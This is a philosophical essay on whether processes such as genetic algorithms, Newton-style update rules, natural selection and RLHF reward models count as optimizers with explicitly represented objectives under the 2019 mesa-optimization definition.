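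An objective's scores can be wrong, even though failing to reach a goal doesn't make the goal false. In the five-bit program, 11101 should score 4. If a faulty memory chip changes the 4 to a 2, the score is wrong about the string, even though the program still selects by it. The function R can never be wrong in this way, because it gives full marks to whatever a system does.

### The scoring line again

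The five-bit program passes all four tests if we look at its scores. It stores them while it runs and uses them to select, and editing the scoring line changes what it selects for. The version without weights keeps its scores only for a progress report, so it fails the use and change tests.

Cummins's distinction complicates this verdict, because the 2019 definition requires an explicitly represented objective *function*, and the function here is the rule for counting 1s. The program executes that rule. The Python interpreter reads the line of text, so the text represents the rule to the interpreter, but a programmer could translate the program into machine code or build it into a chip, and then nothing would represent the rule. The chip would still hold the same scores and choose the same parents. On a strict reading of the definition, the program would be an optimizer only if the system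 boundary included the interpreter, and the chip would not be an optimizer at all.

Hubinger and colleagues can hardly have meant the strict reading, since they count learning algorithms as optimizers without asking whether an interpreter or a chip runs them. The strict reading also leads to a regress. Steiner notes that even Fodor and Pylyshyn did not require a system to represent every rule it follows, because if it needed a further rule to apply each rule, it would never do anything. A system must therefore execute some rules without representing them. A more reasonable reading is that a system explicitly represents an objective function if it computes the function's values for the options, stores those values, and uses them to select an option.

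### An update rule with no objective in it

Even this reading excludes some familiar procedures. In the same exchange, Fowler's correspondent wondered why the 2019 paper insists on explicit representation at all, and gave as an example a single line of Python:

```
y *= 1.5 - x * y * y / 2
```

The line replaces y with y(1.5 − xy²/2). If a program repeats it, y approaches 1/√x, provided that y starts between 0 and √(3/x). For x = 4 the answer is 0.5, and starting from y = 0.4 the first two rounds are

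0.4 × (1.5 − 4 × 0.4² / 2) = 0.4 × 1.18 = 0.472

0.472 × (1.5 − 4 × 0.472² / 2) ≈ 0.472 × 1.0544 ≈ 0.4977.

A third round gives about 0.49998. One can describe the procedure as minimizing |x − 1/y²|, although the program never calculates this quantity. It is zero at the right answer and falls from 2.25 to about 0.489 and then 0.037 over the two rounds shown.

The line comes from Newton's method, a standard way of finding where a function equals zero. The method subtracts from y the function's value divided by its slope. For f(y) = 1/y² − x the slope is −2/y³, so the new value is

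y − (1/y² − x) / (−2/y³) = y + y/2 − xy³/2 = y(1.5 − xy²/2).

The derivation starts with the difference between 1/y² and x, but that difference no longer appears as a separate term in the final expression. Whoever worked out the rule had the objective in mind or on paper, while the computer gets only the final expression.

Fowler at first thought his correspondent was imagining elaborate hardware that makes the same updates as a training program without computing an objective. He guessed that it would be wildly inefficient, like replacing a search algorithm with a gigantic table of precomputed answers. His correspondent replied with the inverse-square-root line, which takes five arithmetic operations. A table that listed the next y for every pair of 32-bit numbers would need 2^64 entries, about 18 billion billion. Leaving out the objective saves work here, because the update doesn't need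 the value of |x − 1/y²|. By Spitzer's reasoning, the table's entries would be explicit representations too, but each would represent the next value of y and none would represent how good a value is.

### Slopes without scores

Gradient descent raises the same difficulty. Suppose that a program should find the w that minimizes the loss L(w) = (w − 3)². The slope of L is 2(w − 3), and each step subtracts a fraction of the slope, say a tenth:

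w ← w − 0.1 × 2(w − 3).

At w = 0, the slope is −6, so w becomes 0.6. The slope there is −4.8, so w becomes 1.08. The program moves w toward 3 without squaring anything. If the loss were (w − 3)² + 100, the steps would not change, because adding a constant does not affect the slope.

People who train neural networks usually write out the loss function, and their software derives the slopes from it. Editing the written loss changes the training, so we can identify where the objective is represented, even though a basic update uses only the slopes. But a programmer can derive the slopes by hand and leave out the loss, and the resulting program would change the weights in exactly the same way. Fowler's correspondent half-remembered a similar case from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Simple policy-gradient methods make an action more or less likely according to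 the reward that followed it. The aim is to maximize the expected reward, but the program uses individual rewards and need never calculate the expectation.

| Procedure | Location | Use | Change | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-bit program | Scores in memory | They set each string's chance of being a parent | Counting 0s makes it select for 0s | A miscount is a wrong score |
| Five-bit program without the weights | Scores in memory | None | No effect on selection | A miscount is still wrong |
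| Inverse-square-root line | Only x, a part of the objective | The line uses x but compares no options | Setting x to 9 moves the target to 1/3 | No score that could be wrong |
| Gradient descent with a hand-derived slope | Only the formula for the slope | Each step uses the slope | Replacing 3 with 5 moves the target to 5 | A slope can be wrong, but there is no score |

### Is the objective in the update rule?

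Denying that such procedures are optimizers would have a strange result, though Hubinger and colleagues might welcome a definition that separates two programs with identical output, since they insist that internal structure decides the matter. Consider a second version of the inverse-square-root program, which calculates |x − 1/y²| after each round and keeps the new y only if this value has fallen. This version passes all four tests. From y = 0.4, it produces exactly the same numbers as the original line. From y = 0.8, however, the next value would be 0.176, where |x − 1/y²| is much larger, so the checking version rejects the step and stays at 0.8. The original line accepts the step and eventually reaches 0.5. The two versions do differ in structure, but the definition would call only the one that gets stuck an optimizer.

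The exclusion would also apply to gradient descent with hand-derived slopes. Hubinger and colleagues say that learning algorithms are optimizers because they search through possible parameters and improve them "with respect to some objective". That explanation doesn't require the objective to be explicit, and it fits the hand-derived version equally well.

The alternative is to say that the update rule itself represents the objective. There is something to this, since one can rewrite the inverse-square-root line as

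y + y(1 − xy²)/2,

and the expression in brackets is zero exactly when y = 1/√x. Someone who knows a little algebra can find the target without running the program. On Kirsh's approach the need for algebra makes the target less explicit than a stored number would be, and in Dennett's terms the program represents it tacitly, as the calculator represents arithmetic. Spitzer argues that tacit representations are genuine ones, because they carry information and have the function of doing so.

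But the rule determines much less than an objective function does. The same line is gradient descent, with steps equal to the slope, on a different function, xy⁴/8 − y²/4. Both this function and |x − 1/y²| have their minimum at the right answer, but they rank other values differently. With x = 4, |x − 1/y²| is 2.25 at y = 0.4 and about 1.63 at y = 0.65, so 0.65 is better. The other function is about −0.027 at 0.4 and −0.016 at 0.65, so 0.4 is better. An objective function is a rule for comparing options, and the line doesn't determine which of these two values is better. So the line tacitly represents a target, but the objective function exists only in a derivation of the line, which can be derived in more than one way.

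It seems best, then, to call such procedures optimizers even though they don't meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition as written. Fowler's correspondent suggested relaxing the clause to cover objectives that one can deduce fairly easily from how the process works. The inverse-square-root line also shows that a process can approach its target quickly and reliably without an explicit objective, so the absence of a computed score is weak evidence that a process is not optimizing.

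### Whether people pass

A reader of the 2019 paper asked on LessWrong whether humans are a central example of optimizers under its definition, and whether trained models would represent their objectives as explicitly as humans do. These questions are awkward for the paper because it uses human brains as its example of mesa-optimizers in nature but doesn't describe how a brain stores its objective function.

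People clearly pass the tests in some situations. Someone who compares flights by price and books the cheapest has a number for each option and chooses by it. If she learns that one fare excludes luggage, she corrects the number and may choose another flight. She can say what she is comparing and can switch to comparing journey times. An objective that ranks all her options in life, including whether to travel at all, is much harder to find. She may want several things she has never weighed against one another, and much of what she does involves no comparison.

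By the search-based definition, a person could stop optimizing at a task by becoming good at it. Cummins describes how people find out why an appliance won't start. A novice has the goal of starting it and believes that it won't start if it is unplugged, and from these works out that the plug needs checking. An expert checks the plug without needing to infer anything. If the expert merely executes a rule, that step involves neither a search nor a represented goal.

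It is also unclear what counts as a location in a brain. Steiner considers it settled that the brain does not give each content its own neuron or fixed group of neurons. This does not necessarily rule out explicit representation, since the location test allows a representation to be spread out. The strengths of the connections between neurons are a harder case, because the same connections store many pieces of knowledge at once. On Steiner's account they explicitly represent none of this knowledge, while on Clark and Clapin's account they explicitly represent whatever knowledge the brain can easily use. A person's lasting preferences may well be stored this way. The same disagreement applies to artificial neural networks, which also store what they have learned in connection strengths and are the systems for which Hubinger and colleagues designed their definition.

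According to the reply to the reader's question, humans are a rather odd case because evolution selected them for an objective that AI developers are unlikely to choose. The reply also described two ways AI might progress. If progress comes mainly from larger models and more computing power, trained systems will probably represent objectives roughly as humans do. If it comes from designs in which each component has a planned role, such as searching through possible futures, the objectives will be more explicit. The reply tentatively favoured planned designs as safer and easier to interpret, but predicted that larger models would perform better given enough computing power. If that is right, the most capable systems might be the hardest to classify by a test of explicit representation.

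## Whether including the environment makes fitness a represented objective

A wide system boundary around the beetles includes the birds and bark that help brown beetles outbreed green ones. Someone who wants natural selection to count as an optimizer under the 2019 definition could therefore argue that the objective is inside the system, and that critics such as Fowler drew the boundary too narrowly.

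### The argument in premises

Fowler argues that evolution is not a separate system by contrasting it with design. When a person designs a bottle cap, one system does the optimizing and the cap is what it optimizes. Evolution has no such pair, unless one replies, as Fowler anticipated, that "the system optimises itself". His correspondent didn't see why this mattered, since one can point to a system that orchestrates some optimization processes and not others.

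The search-based definition supports the correspondent here. It requires a system to run a search internally, but not to be separate from the things it searches through. For example, a genetic algorithm's population sits in the memory of the same program that scores it. Hubinger and colleagues also say they generally think of a base optimizer as a straightforward algorithm, not an intelligent agent. But anyone who calls natural selection an optimizer still has to say what the system is, and the wide boundary is one way to do so.

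The following is a reconstruction of how an argument from the wide boundary would have to go:

1. An optimizer's objective must be explicitly represented within it.
2. Organisms and their surroundings together settle the organisms' reproductive success.
3. A wide boundary therefore contains everything that determines fitness.
4. A system that contains everything that determines a function explicitly represents that function.
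5. Therefore, under a wide boundary, natural selection meets the representation clause.

Premise 1 comes from the definition and explains why the conclusion matters. Premise 2 is hard to deny once it allows for chance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* entry, philosophers of biology widely agree that an organism's fitness is a probabilistic disposition, comparable to fragility. On this view, organisms and their surroundings determine the probability of each possible number of offspring, and the actual number is a matter of chance. Some philosophers add that a trait's fitness depends on its distribution in the population, but a wide boundary includes the population too.

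Premise 3 then holds if the boundary is wide enough. It may have to be very wide, because beetles need plants and plants need the sun. If someone has drawn such a boundary, the argument depends on premise 4.

### Containing and representing

A ball rolls in a valley where the ground at horizontal position x has height x². The shape of the ground determines the ball's height at every position, so at x = 2 its height is 4. The valley and the ball together contain everything that determines this function, but nothing in the valley represents it. If a surveyor left a contour map under a stone, the valley would contain a representation of height, but the map wouldn't affect how the ball rolls. Redrawing the contour lines would leave the ball's path unchanged, while digging a trench would change the path and make the map out of date.

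Premise 4 is therefore false as it stands. The map also rules out an easy repair, because it shows that a system can contain a representation of the function it seems to minimize without having that function as its objective. Biology textbooks are like the map. They define fitness and give formulas for it, and one of the boundaries Fowler listed, around all the matter on the surface of the Earth, includes every copy. But if printers replaced the formulas with wrong ones, brown beetles would go on spreading at the same rate. A textbook can affect selection if a conservationist reads about fitness and then moves beetles from one forest to another, but she is then acting partly as a breeder.

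Premise 4 would also make a forest represent far too much. The same birds, bark and weather determine a beetle's expected number of offspring, its chance of leaving any, its expected number of great-grandchildren, and how much these numbers vary from year to year. These quantities can rank types differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which one organism has two offspring every year while another has one in odd years and three in even years. Both average two, but over two generations the first line multiplies by 2 × 2 = 4 and the second by 1 × 3 = 3. After ten generations, the first line is about 4.2 times as large as the second, since (4/3)^5 ≈ 4.2.

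Brandon's formula for fitness accordingly starts from the expected number of offspring and subtracts a correction for variance:

fitness of O in E = Σ P(Q)·Q − f(E, σ²).

Here O is the organism, E its environment, Q a possible number of offspring, P(Q) its probability and σ² the variance. Brandon leaves the form of f open until the details of the case are specified. According to the encyclopedia's entry, f would need an indefinite number of further terms, because competitors answer every reproductive strategy with a counter-strategy. Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey have proposed a single definition instead, based on how an organism's possible lines of descent grow in the very long run.

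If containing what determines a function were enough to represent it, the forest would represent all of these functions, and the claim that its objective is fitness would not single out any of them. A defender could choose the function that best predicts which types spread, but that would be the theorist's choice, and nothing in the forest marks that function as the one selection uses.

Tonneau, discussing William Ramsey's work on representation in cognitive science, similarly warns that if the term is used loosely enough, one could claim that a stomach "represents" mathematical functions because of the states it passes through during digestion. Premise 4 permits this claim, so a defender of the wide boundary needs a narrower condition that a habitat meets and a stomach does not.

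### A savannah and the four tests

The tests of location, use, change and error offer such conditions. Suppose that fast gazelles on a savannah tend to leave more offspring because cheetahs catch the slow ones.

The cheetahs are the most promising location for an objective, since their speed sets the speed a gazelle needs. But a gazelle's fitness also depends on grass, drought, disease and other gazelles. The location test allows a representation to be spread out, so the defender could say that all of these together represent the objective. The part representing the objective would then be almost the whole savannah, and it would be unclear what distinguishes it from the rest.

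The savannah meets the use criterion less well. Cheetahs affect which gazelles breed, but nothing in the process uses a cheetah as a representation of gazelle fitness. The chase affects breeding the way a pull stretches Cummins's rubber band. A cheetah's brain may well represent one gazelle as slower than another, and this may guide its choice of prey and so affect selection. But the brain represents how easy a gazelle is to catch, not its reproductive success.

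The savannah does best on the test of change. If rangers remove the cheetahs, speed loses much of its advantage, and resistance to drought may matter more. Fowler guessed that changing the environment in this way would be nature's equivalent of rewriting AlphaZero's conditions for checkmate, but added that the environment provides no explicit representation. The test helps explain why he was right to add this. A programmer who replaces "1" with "0" in the scoring line changes the target to what the new symbol stands for. Removing the cheetahs also shifts the target, but no symbol has a new meaning that matches the shift, so the rangers would have to work out or observe what selection now favours.

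The error test is whether a savannah could misrepresent a gazelle's fitness. If lightning kills the fastest gazelle before it breeds, one could call this a mistaken score of zero. There is some basis for this description, because the gazelle's actual number of offspring differs from its expected number. But the only candidate for the mistaken score is the number of offspring itself, and whether that number can serve as a score is the hardest question about the wide boundary.

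### The case for a habitat that evaluates

The best defence of the wide boundary gives up premise 4 and compares the physical processes that influence copying in a computer and in a habitat. When the five-bit program scores 11101, voltage changes in a chip affect which strings the machine copies. When a bird overlooks a brown beetle on bark, light and nerve impulses affect which beetles leave copies. Hubinger and colleagues make optimization depend on the algorithm that a system physically implements, so the programmer's intentions shouldn't matter. On this defence, if the computer's process counts as an evaluation, the habitat's should too.

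Some work in the philosophy of computation supports this defence. The simple counterfactual account of computation implies that every deterministic physical system computes some function, and many philosophers see this as a reason to reject it. Jack Copeland added conditions to the account to avoid this result. In *Does the solar system compute the laws of motion?*, Campbell and Yang (2021) argue that his version has the same result, and they suggest accepting the simple account despite how odd this is. If they are right, a deterministic forest computes something, perhaps the next generation of beetles from the present one.

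The LessWrong essay *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves* uses a strict definition of optimization, under which a procedure must actually evaluate the objective function. It holds that evolution does this using real consequences, whereas a planner has to predict them. A child who cared only about inclusive genetic fitness would need to work out how a stubbed toe might affect her reproduction years later. Selection needs no such prediction, and the essay describes its evaluation as coming "for free", because the consequences occur on their own.

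The appeal to computation is the weaker part of this defence. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir argues that a system computes only if some of its physical magnitudes represent something, and so denies that stomachs, hurricanes and rocks compute. On his view, we would have to show that a forest represents things before calling it a computer, which makes the defence circular. On Michael Rescorla's theory in *Computational Implementation* (2016), a system must instead move reliably between computational states, following a model's mechanical instructions. A forest might meet this condition for some model. But a process can compute the next generation without computing a score for each beetle, and some philosophers think that systems can compute without representing anything.

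### Evaluation, copying and luck

A more direct answer is that the five-bit program evaluates a string before copying it, whereas in the forest the supposed evaluation and the copying are one event. After the program has given 11101 a score of 4, but before it has copied anything, a programmer could stop it, change the 4 to 0 and let it continue. The string would then leave no copies, even though its bits were unchanged. The forest has no point at which someone could make such a change, because nothing in it records a value of 1.1 offspring for a beetle before the beetle breeds. The result of the supposed evaluation comes into existence only as the offspring do.

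The defender also has to decide what the habitat's evaluation produces. One candidate is expected fitness. The brown type's expected number of surviving offspring is 1.1, but no single beetle has 1.1 offspring, and the number is an average over possible outcomes, including ones that didn't happen. A biologist can estimate it from many beetles, but selection doesn't depend on her estimate. Another candidate is realized offspring, which the forest does contain, as young beetles. But their number can't guide the copying, because it is the number of copies. Saying that selection favours beetles with more realized offspring would also bring back the empty truth that defining fitness as an expected value was meant to avoid.

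Even if expected fitness is a real disposition of organisms in their surroundings, and not just an estimate, it doesn't represent the reproduction it helps cause. Fragility likewise helps explain why a glass breaks without representing breaking. Mohan Matthen and André Ariew reject the causal view for the fitness of traits, which, according to the encyclopedia, they call "a measure of evolutionary change not a cause". Anyone who claims that fitness is a represented objective should still prefer the disposition view, since selection could use fitness only if fitness were a cause.

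Only one quantity in the forest, the brown share of the population, records past success and affects later copying. It has grown because brown beetles did well, and a larger share means more brown parents. But a larger share doesn't give any single brown beetle a better chance of reproducing, except where a type's advantage depends on how common it is. The share is like the number of copies of 10110 in the five-bit program, which the program keeps in addition to each copy's score.

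### A program that never counts

If every genetic algorithm kept evaluation apart from copying, this answer would separate such programs neatly from nature. But a programmer can replace the scoring and selection lines of the five-bit program with these:

```
parents = []
while len(parents) < 4:
    s = random.choice(population)
    if random.choice(s) == "1":
        parents.append(s)
```

The program picks a string at random, checks one of its bits at random, and copies the string if that bit is 1. Once picked, 10110 is copied with probability 3/5, 11101 with probability 4/5, and each of the other two with probability 1/5. Since the program is equally likely to pick any of them, their chances of becoming the next parent are in the ratio 3 : 1 : 4 : 1, exactly as in the scoring version, even though the program never counts the 1s in any string. It needs about nine attempts on average to find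 four parents.

Looking at one bit is like a bird encountering one beetle. The look determines whether the string leaves a copy this time, but only the average over many looks would show whether the string has three 1s or four. The string's expected success, like the beetle's, is a disposition, and no part of the program stores its value. So under the representation clause, the scoring version has an explicitly represented objective and this version does not, although both change the population with the same probabilities. It would be odd to insist that only one of them optimizes, just as it would be with the two versions of the inverse-square-root program.

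The answer to the defender therefore partly succeeds. It shows that a wide boundary doesn't make fitness an explicitly represented objective, because the habitat doesn't store a fitness value for each beetle and use it to guide the beetle's copying. It doesn't show that natural selection fails to optimize in some broader sense, and it doesn't distinguish nature from computers. The program that never counts still differs from the forest in one respect, because anyone who reads its code can find the target in the test for "1" and reverse it with a single edit.

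Evaluation and copying are sometimes separate in nature too. A peahen may inspect several males before she mates with one. If her brain ranks them, the ranking exists before the mating and helps determine which male leaves offspring. But she ranks males by how attractive they are, and a male's fitness also depends on whether he escapes foxes and finds food. So some causes of natural selection are real evaluators, but none of them evaluates fitness as a whole.

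### A breeder, a plate and a wild habitat

Whether a wider boundary brings in a represented objective depends on what it encloses. Suppose a dog breeder works from a written standard that sets a height of 60 centimetres. The system includes this standard if its boundary encloses the breeder and her papers, but not if it encloses only the dogs. Once included, the standard passes all four tests. It has a location, the breeder uses it to decide which dogs mate, and if the kennel club changes 60 to 50, she starts to select shorter dogs. Her measurements can also be wrong, for instance if she misreads the tape. The standard therefore represents the target she selects for, although it doesn't fully determine which dogs reproduce, because a dog of the right height may still be infertile.

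In an exchange with Stevan Harnad, *On Fodor on Darwinian Evolution*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor suspects that this comparison misled Darwin into a "fallacy of subtraction", in which one starts with breeding and supposes that natural selection is what remains without the breeder. Harnad replies that Darwin made no such mistake. A breeder consciously decides which traits will succeed, while in nature success in a given environment determines which genotypes spread, without any conscious decision.

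Fodor worried that without a mind there is no fact about which of two linked traits selection favours. Blackburn (2007), in *Why Pigs Don't Have Wings*, answers that one trait can cause a reproductive advantage while the other merely accompanies it. Eyes contain proteins that make an animal slightly heavier, but the advantage comes from sensitivity to light, not from the extra weight. In a letter printed alongside Blackburn's, Tim Lewens imagines dyeing polar bears green. If they did just as well, this would be evidence that selection favoured warm fur and that whiteness came along with it. The experiment could not separate being white from matching the snow, but Lewens thinks this is harmless, since the bears match the snow by being white. Blackburn thinks hares and ptarmigan that change colour with the seasons settle the matter, because they show that camouflage helps in general and whiteness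 helps only against a white background.

These replies give natural selection a criterion that doesn't depend on anyone's purposes. But that criterion consists of causes and effects, which researchers have to discover by dyeing fur or comparing species, whereas the breeder consults a written one. Fodor was wrong to think that selection for a trait requires a mind, but removing the breeder does remove the representation of the criterion.

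An antibiotic plate falls between these cases. A microbiologist spreads bacteria on a plate that contains an antibiotic, and mainly resistant cells grow. A boundary around the bacteria and the plate includes the drug, which is easy to locate, and a higher dose shifts selection towards more resistant cells. But the drug kills cells by interfering with their chemistry, and nothing in the process uses it to represent resistance. A boundary that also includes the microbiologist and her notebook does include a representation, perhaps a note that she wants cells that can survive a certain dose. But she used the note when she prepared the plate, so changing it afterwards doesn't affect which cells grow, whereas changing a breed standard affects the next choice of mates.

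The note is therefore like a loss function that a programmer uses to derive a slope by hand and then leaves out of the program. If the microbiologist checks the plate every day and uses her notes to choose the next dose, she becomes more like the breeder. A river polluted with the same antibiotic could favour the same resistant cells without any note. However widely we draw the boundary around that river, we add water, stones and other organisms to the bacteria, but no statement of a target that anything uses.

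### Human raters and learned reward models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people play a role like the breeder's, because developers use their judgements of a language model's answers to train it further. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the environment in RLHF as "partly social", because the reward comes from human judgement or from a learned substitute for it. Fowler noticed the resemblance to evolution and claimed that any machine learning that relies on human feedback lacks an internal representation of its objective. This claim fits a program that is adjusted directly from a person's rating of every answer. Like the program whose user clicks on pictures, it doesn't contain the criterion behind its scores.

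The usual method, however, puts a substitute for the raters inside the system boundary. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains that developers first train a language model on example answers. Raters then compare answers to the same prompt, and these comparisons are used to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, developers train the language model to produce answers that score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier version.

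The reward model learns numbers from choices through a simple rule. If two answers have scores s₁ and s₂, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂)).

The probability is 1/2 when the scores are equal and about 0.73 when they are 2 and 1. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the raters' choices. A boundary around the training software then contains an objective but no people. The reward model has a location, its scores guide the updates, and developers can change the target by replacing it. Fowler's claim therefore holds for direct feedback but not for this arrangement.

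The reward model can also mispredict the judgements of the people it replaces. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, the researchers collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs and took the majority. The reward models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average. Disagreement exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness but was about 15% for lists. Since the researchers constructed the pairs to expose particular biases, 39.4% is not an error rate for ordinary answers.

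The mismatch seems to come partly from the training data. In a sample of the data behind these reward models, when only one of two answers used jargon, annotators had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. The models may have turned such slight preferences into general rules. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the models further on examples designed to correct the biases, average disagreement fell to 32.5%.

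Another source of error is the existing language model from which developers usually build a reward model. Christian (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten reward models score every possible single-token answer to questions about values. (A token is a word or piece of a word.) When the question asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored forms of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest, even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, then trained their own reward models on identical data and found that such differences were repeatable and surprisingly durable. The raters' choices therefore don't fully determine the program's objective.

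*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) concludes that reward models capture human preferences effectively, although less well when the distinctions are subtle. One model reached 79.6% accuracy on the easier of two benchmarks. Even an imperfect representation is enough for the 2019 definition, which requires an objective within the system but doesn't require it to match what people wanted.

There may not always be a human preference for the reward model to get wrong. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that identical content received ratings across the entire scale in one dataset, and suggests that annotators may have no real preference among routine answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* raises the possibility that a rater's judgements shift with their state, whereas the standard method treats disagreement as noise around a fixed preference. The reward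 model's scores guide training either way, but if a rater would call the same greeting excellent in the morning and poor in the afternoon, there may be no correct score for it.

Some developers leave out the reward model and directly raise the probability of the answers that people preferred. Christian and colleagues call this implicit reward modelling, and they show that one can still calculate a reward afterwards. Let π₁(y|x) and π₂(y|x) be the probabilities that two language models give answer y to prompt x. Under mild conditions, one can treat the second model as the result of training the first on the reward

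r(x, y) = c(x) + β log(π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x)),

where c doesn't depend on the answer and β is a constant. This works for any pair of models, including two that different companies trained separately.

A biologist can do the same with beetles. If the brown share rises from 50% to 52.4% in a generation, she can divide 52.4 by 47.6 and conclude that brown beetles did 1.10 times as well as green ones. She would get the same figure if both types had equal expected fitness and a storm happened to kill more of the green beetles. In both the beetle and training cases, the score is calculated from the change it is supposed to explain, so being able to calculate it is no evidence that anything in the forest or the training program represented it beforehand.

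## Fitness that changes with the evolving population

Fowler's other strong argument is that if the target of evolution shifts as the population changes, it cannot be something the system represents. This would explain why searching for a stored fitness value in the forest or on the savannah is hopeless.

### Mountains and a lazy river

Fowler borrows a comparison from physics. A force field assigns a push, with a direction and a strength, to every point in a space. Some force fields are conservative, which means the push is the downhill slope of a landscape and all the points can be ranked by height. A ball that rolls through such a field with plenty of friction ends up in a hollow and stops.

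His contrasting example is a theme-park ride, the Lazy River, in which underwater fans drive water round a level channel. A ball drifts round for as long as the fans run. No landscape could show the ball rolling downhill all the way round, though it might seem to be doing so at each point, because after one lap it would have to be both lower than when it started and back in the same place.

However, a field that is not the slope of any landscape need not send things round in endless cycles. Water swirls as it drains from a basin, and no landscape has that swirling motion as its slope. But the water keeps getting closer to the plughole, so its distance from the plughole works as a score. Fowler's argument therefore needs populations that return to an earlier state, and he thinks biologists have observed one.

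### Orange, blue and yellow throats

His example is the side-blotched lizard, whose males have orange, blue or yellow throats. The New York Times (2026) describes how each kind behaves. Orange males fight for large territories and guard as many as six females. Blue males guard one or two and help one another against orange males. Yellow males hold no territory and mate secretly with females that other males are guarding. The three kinds compete as in rock-paper-scissors. Orange males take females from blue ones, yellow males slip past orange ones that have too much ground to watch, and blue males chase yellow ones away.

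Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively studied these lizards from 1990 to 1995 on a 250-metre sandstone outcrop in Merced County, California. They marked the adults individually and mapped their home ranges from daily sightings. The study included 62 to 127 males and 106 to 189 females each year from 1991 to 1995. They estimated a male's fitness by counting the females that lived only on his range and adding his share of the females whose ranges overlapped those of several males. *An introduction to evolutionary game theory* (Hilbe, 2025) reproduces part of their 1996 report.

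Blue males were common in 1991, orange males in 1992, yellow males in 1993 and 1994, and blue males again in 1995. The effects of neighbours fitted this order. In 1992, a blue male had sole access to 0.11 fewer females on average for each orange neighbour, while a yellow male had sole access to 0.23 more and a share in others equivalent to 0.54 females. For each yellow neighbour, a blue male gained a share equivalent to 0.25 females. These are statistical associations, and a single cycle is weak evidence that the population would keep cycling.

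*Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity* (Friedman, Magnani and colleagues, 2017) used a much longer record of yearly counts, from 1990 to 2013, together with counts from three other outcrops that researchers had stocked in 1999 with lizards from laboratory crosses, making a different colour most common on each. The record showed oscillations of four to five years, and the estimated payoffs confirmed that each colour has another that does best against it. But each colour did worst against itself, which gives rare colours an advantage and damps the cycle. If temperature and population density had stayed at their averages, the estimated shares would have settled at about 38% orange, 40% blue and 22% yellow within five to eight years, even from quite extreme starting points.

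The real populations didn't settle, because hot summers and crowding kept changing the mix they were heading towards, which Friedman and colleagues call "an erratic moving target". Their path was therefore more like a spiral towards a shifting point than a fixed loop. The weather also brought the cycles on the four outcrops roughly into step within ten generations.

Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, found that orange and blue males differ at a single region of the genome. All 44 orange males they tested had two copies of one version, and 42 of 45 blue males had at least one copy of the other. Yellow males had no version of their own, and most were genetically like blue ones. The researchers suggest that a male with the blue version turns yellow when he cannot get a territory. If so, the older models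 with three inherited colours, including Friedman and colleagues', have the wrong genetics. The return of yellow throats would also be a poor example of Fowler's idea of a structure that evolves, disappears and evolves again. Corl and colleagues still think that the three kinds of male play rock-paper-scissors and that their numbers cycle.

### When fitnesses stay constant

Fowler's argument doesn't need the lizards to be a perfect example, since a cycle that selection can produce in principle would do. This is easier to examine with the replicator equation, which Drozhzhin, Yakushkina and Bratus (2019), in *Fitness Optimization and Evolution of Permanent Replicator Systems*, describe as the classical model of evolution. Let xᵢ be the share of type i in a population and fᵢ its fitness, here meaning its growth rate. The mean fitness is f̄ = Σ xᵢfᵢ, and

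dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

A type spreads when its fitness is above the mean and shrinks when it is below. The equation leaves out mutation and chance.

Suppose first that each type's fitness is constant. The mean then changes only because the shares do:

df̄/dt = Σ fᵢ · dxᵢ/dt = Σ xᵢfᵢ(fᵢ − f̄) = Σ xᵢfᵢ² − f̄².

The last expression is the variance in fitness, the average squared distance from the mean. It is never negative, and it is zero only when all the types present are equally fit. If we treat the beetles' 1.1 and 1.0 as growth rates and half the beetles are brown, the mean is 1.05. Both types are 0.05 from the mean, so the variance is 0.05² = 0.0025, and the mean rises at 0.0025 per generation. It keeps rising, but more and more slowly, as the population approaches all brown. Selection therefore moves the population uphill on a landscape whose height is mean fitness, which is the kind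 of landscape Fowler says evolution lacks.

### Rock, paper, scissors

In frequency-dependent selection, a type's fitness depends on how common the types in the population are. Let three types play rock-paper-scissors against randomly chosen members of the population, and let a win add 1 to fitness, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If r, p and s are the shares of rock, paper and scissors, then

f_R = s − p, f_P = r − s, f_S = p − r.

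The mean fitness is r(s − p) + p(r − s) + s(p − r) = 0 for any shares r, p and s of rock, paper and scissors, because one player's win is another's loss. In a population of 60% rock, 30% paper and 10% scissors, the three fitnesses are −0.2, 0.5 and −0.3. Paper spreads until it is common enough for scissors to do well, and then scissors spreads until it is common enough for rock to do well.

Since the mean is zero, each type's share grows at a proportional rate equal to its fitness. The product of the three shares grows at the sum of these rates:

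d(rps)/dt = rps(f_R + f_P + f_S) = 0.

In this example the product of the three shares stays at 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.018. The combinations of shares with that product form a closed loop around the point where each type has a third of the population and the product is 1/27, or about 0.037. With all three types present, the shares would stay constant only at that central point, so the population keeps moving round the loop and repeatedly returns to 60%, 30% and 10%.

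No score, continuous or not, that depends only on the shares can rise throughout a full cycle, because it would have to end higher than it began for exactly the same population. A score that also depended on the date could rise forever, but one could construct such a score for any process, just as one can construct the function R for any behaviour.

Selection can therefore produce a Lazy River, but only under rather special conditions. Two types aren't enough, because one type's share of the population then describes the whole state, and that share can only move up or down a line. To return to where it started, it would have to pass through the same values in the opposite direction, but the equation gives only one direction at each value. If the lizards have only two inherited versions, a lasting cycle needs something this simple equation leaves out, such as the delay between generations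 or changes in how many males turn yellow.

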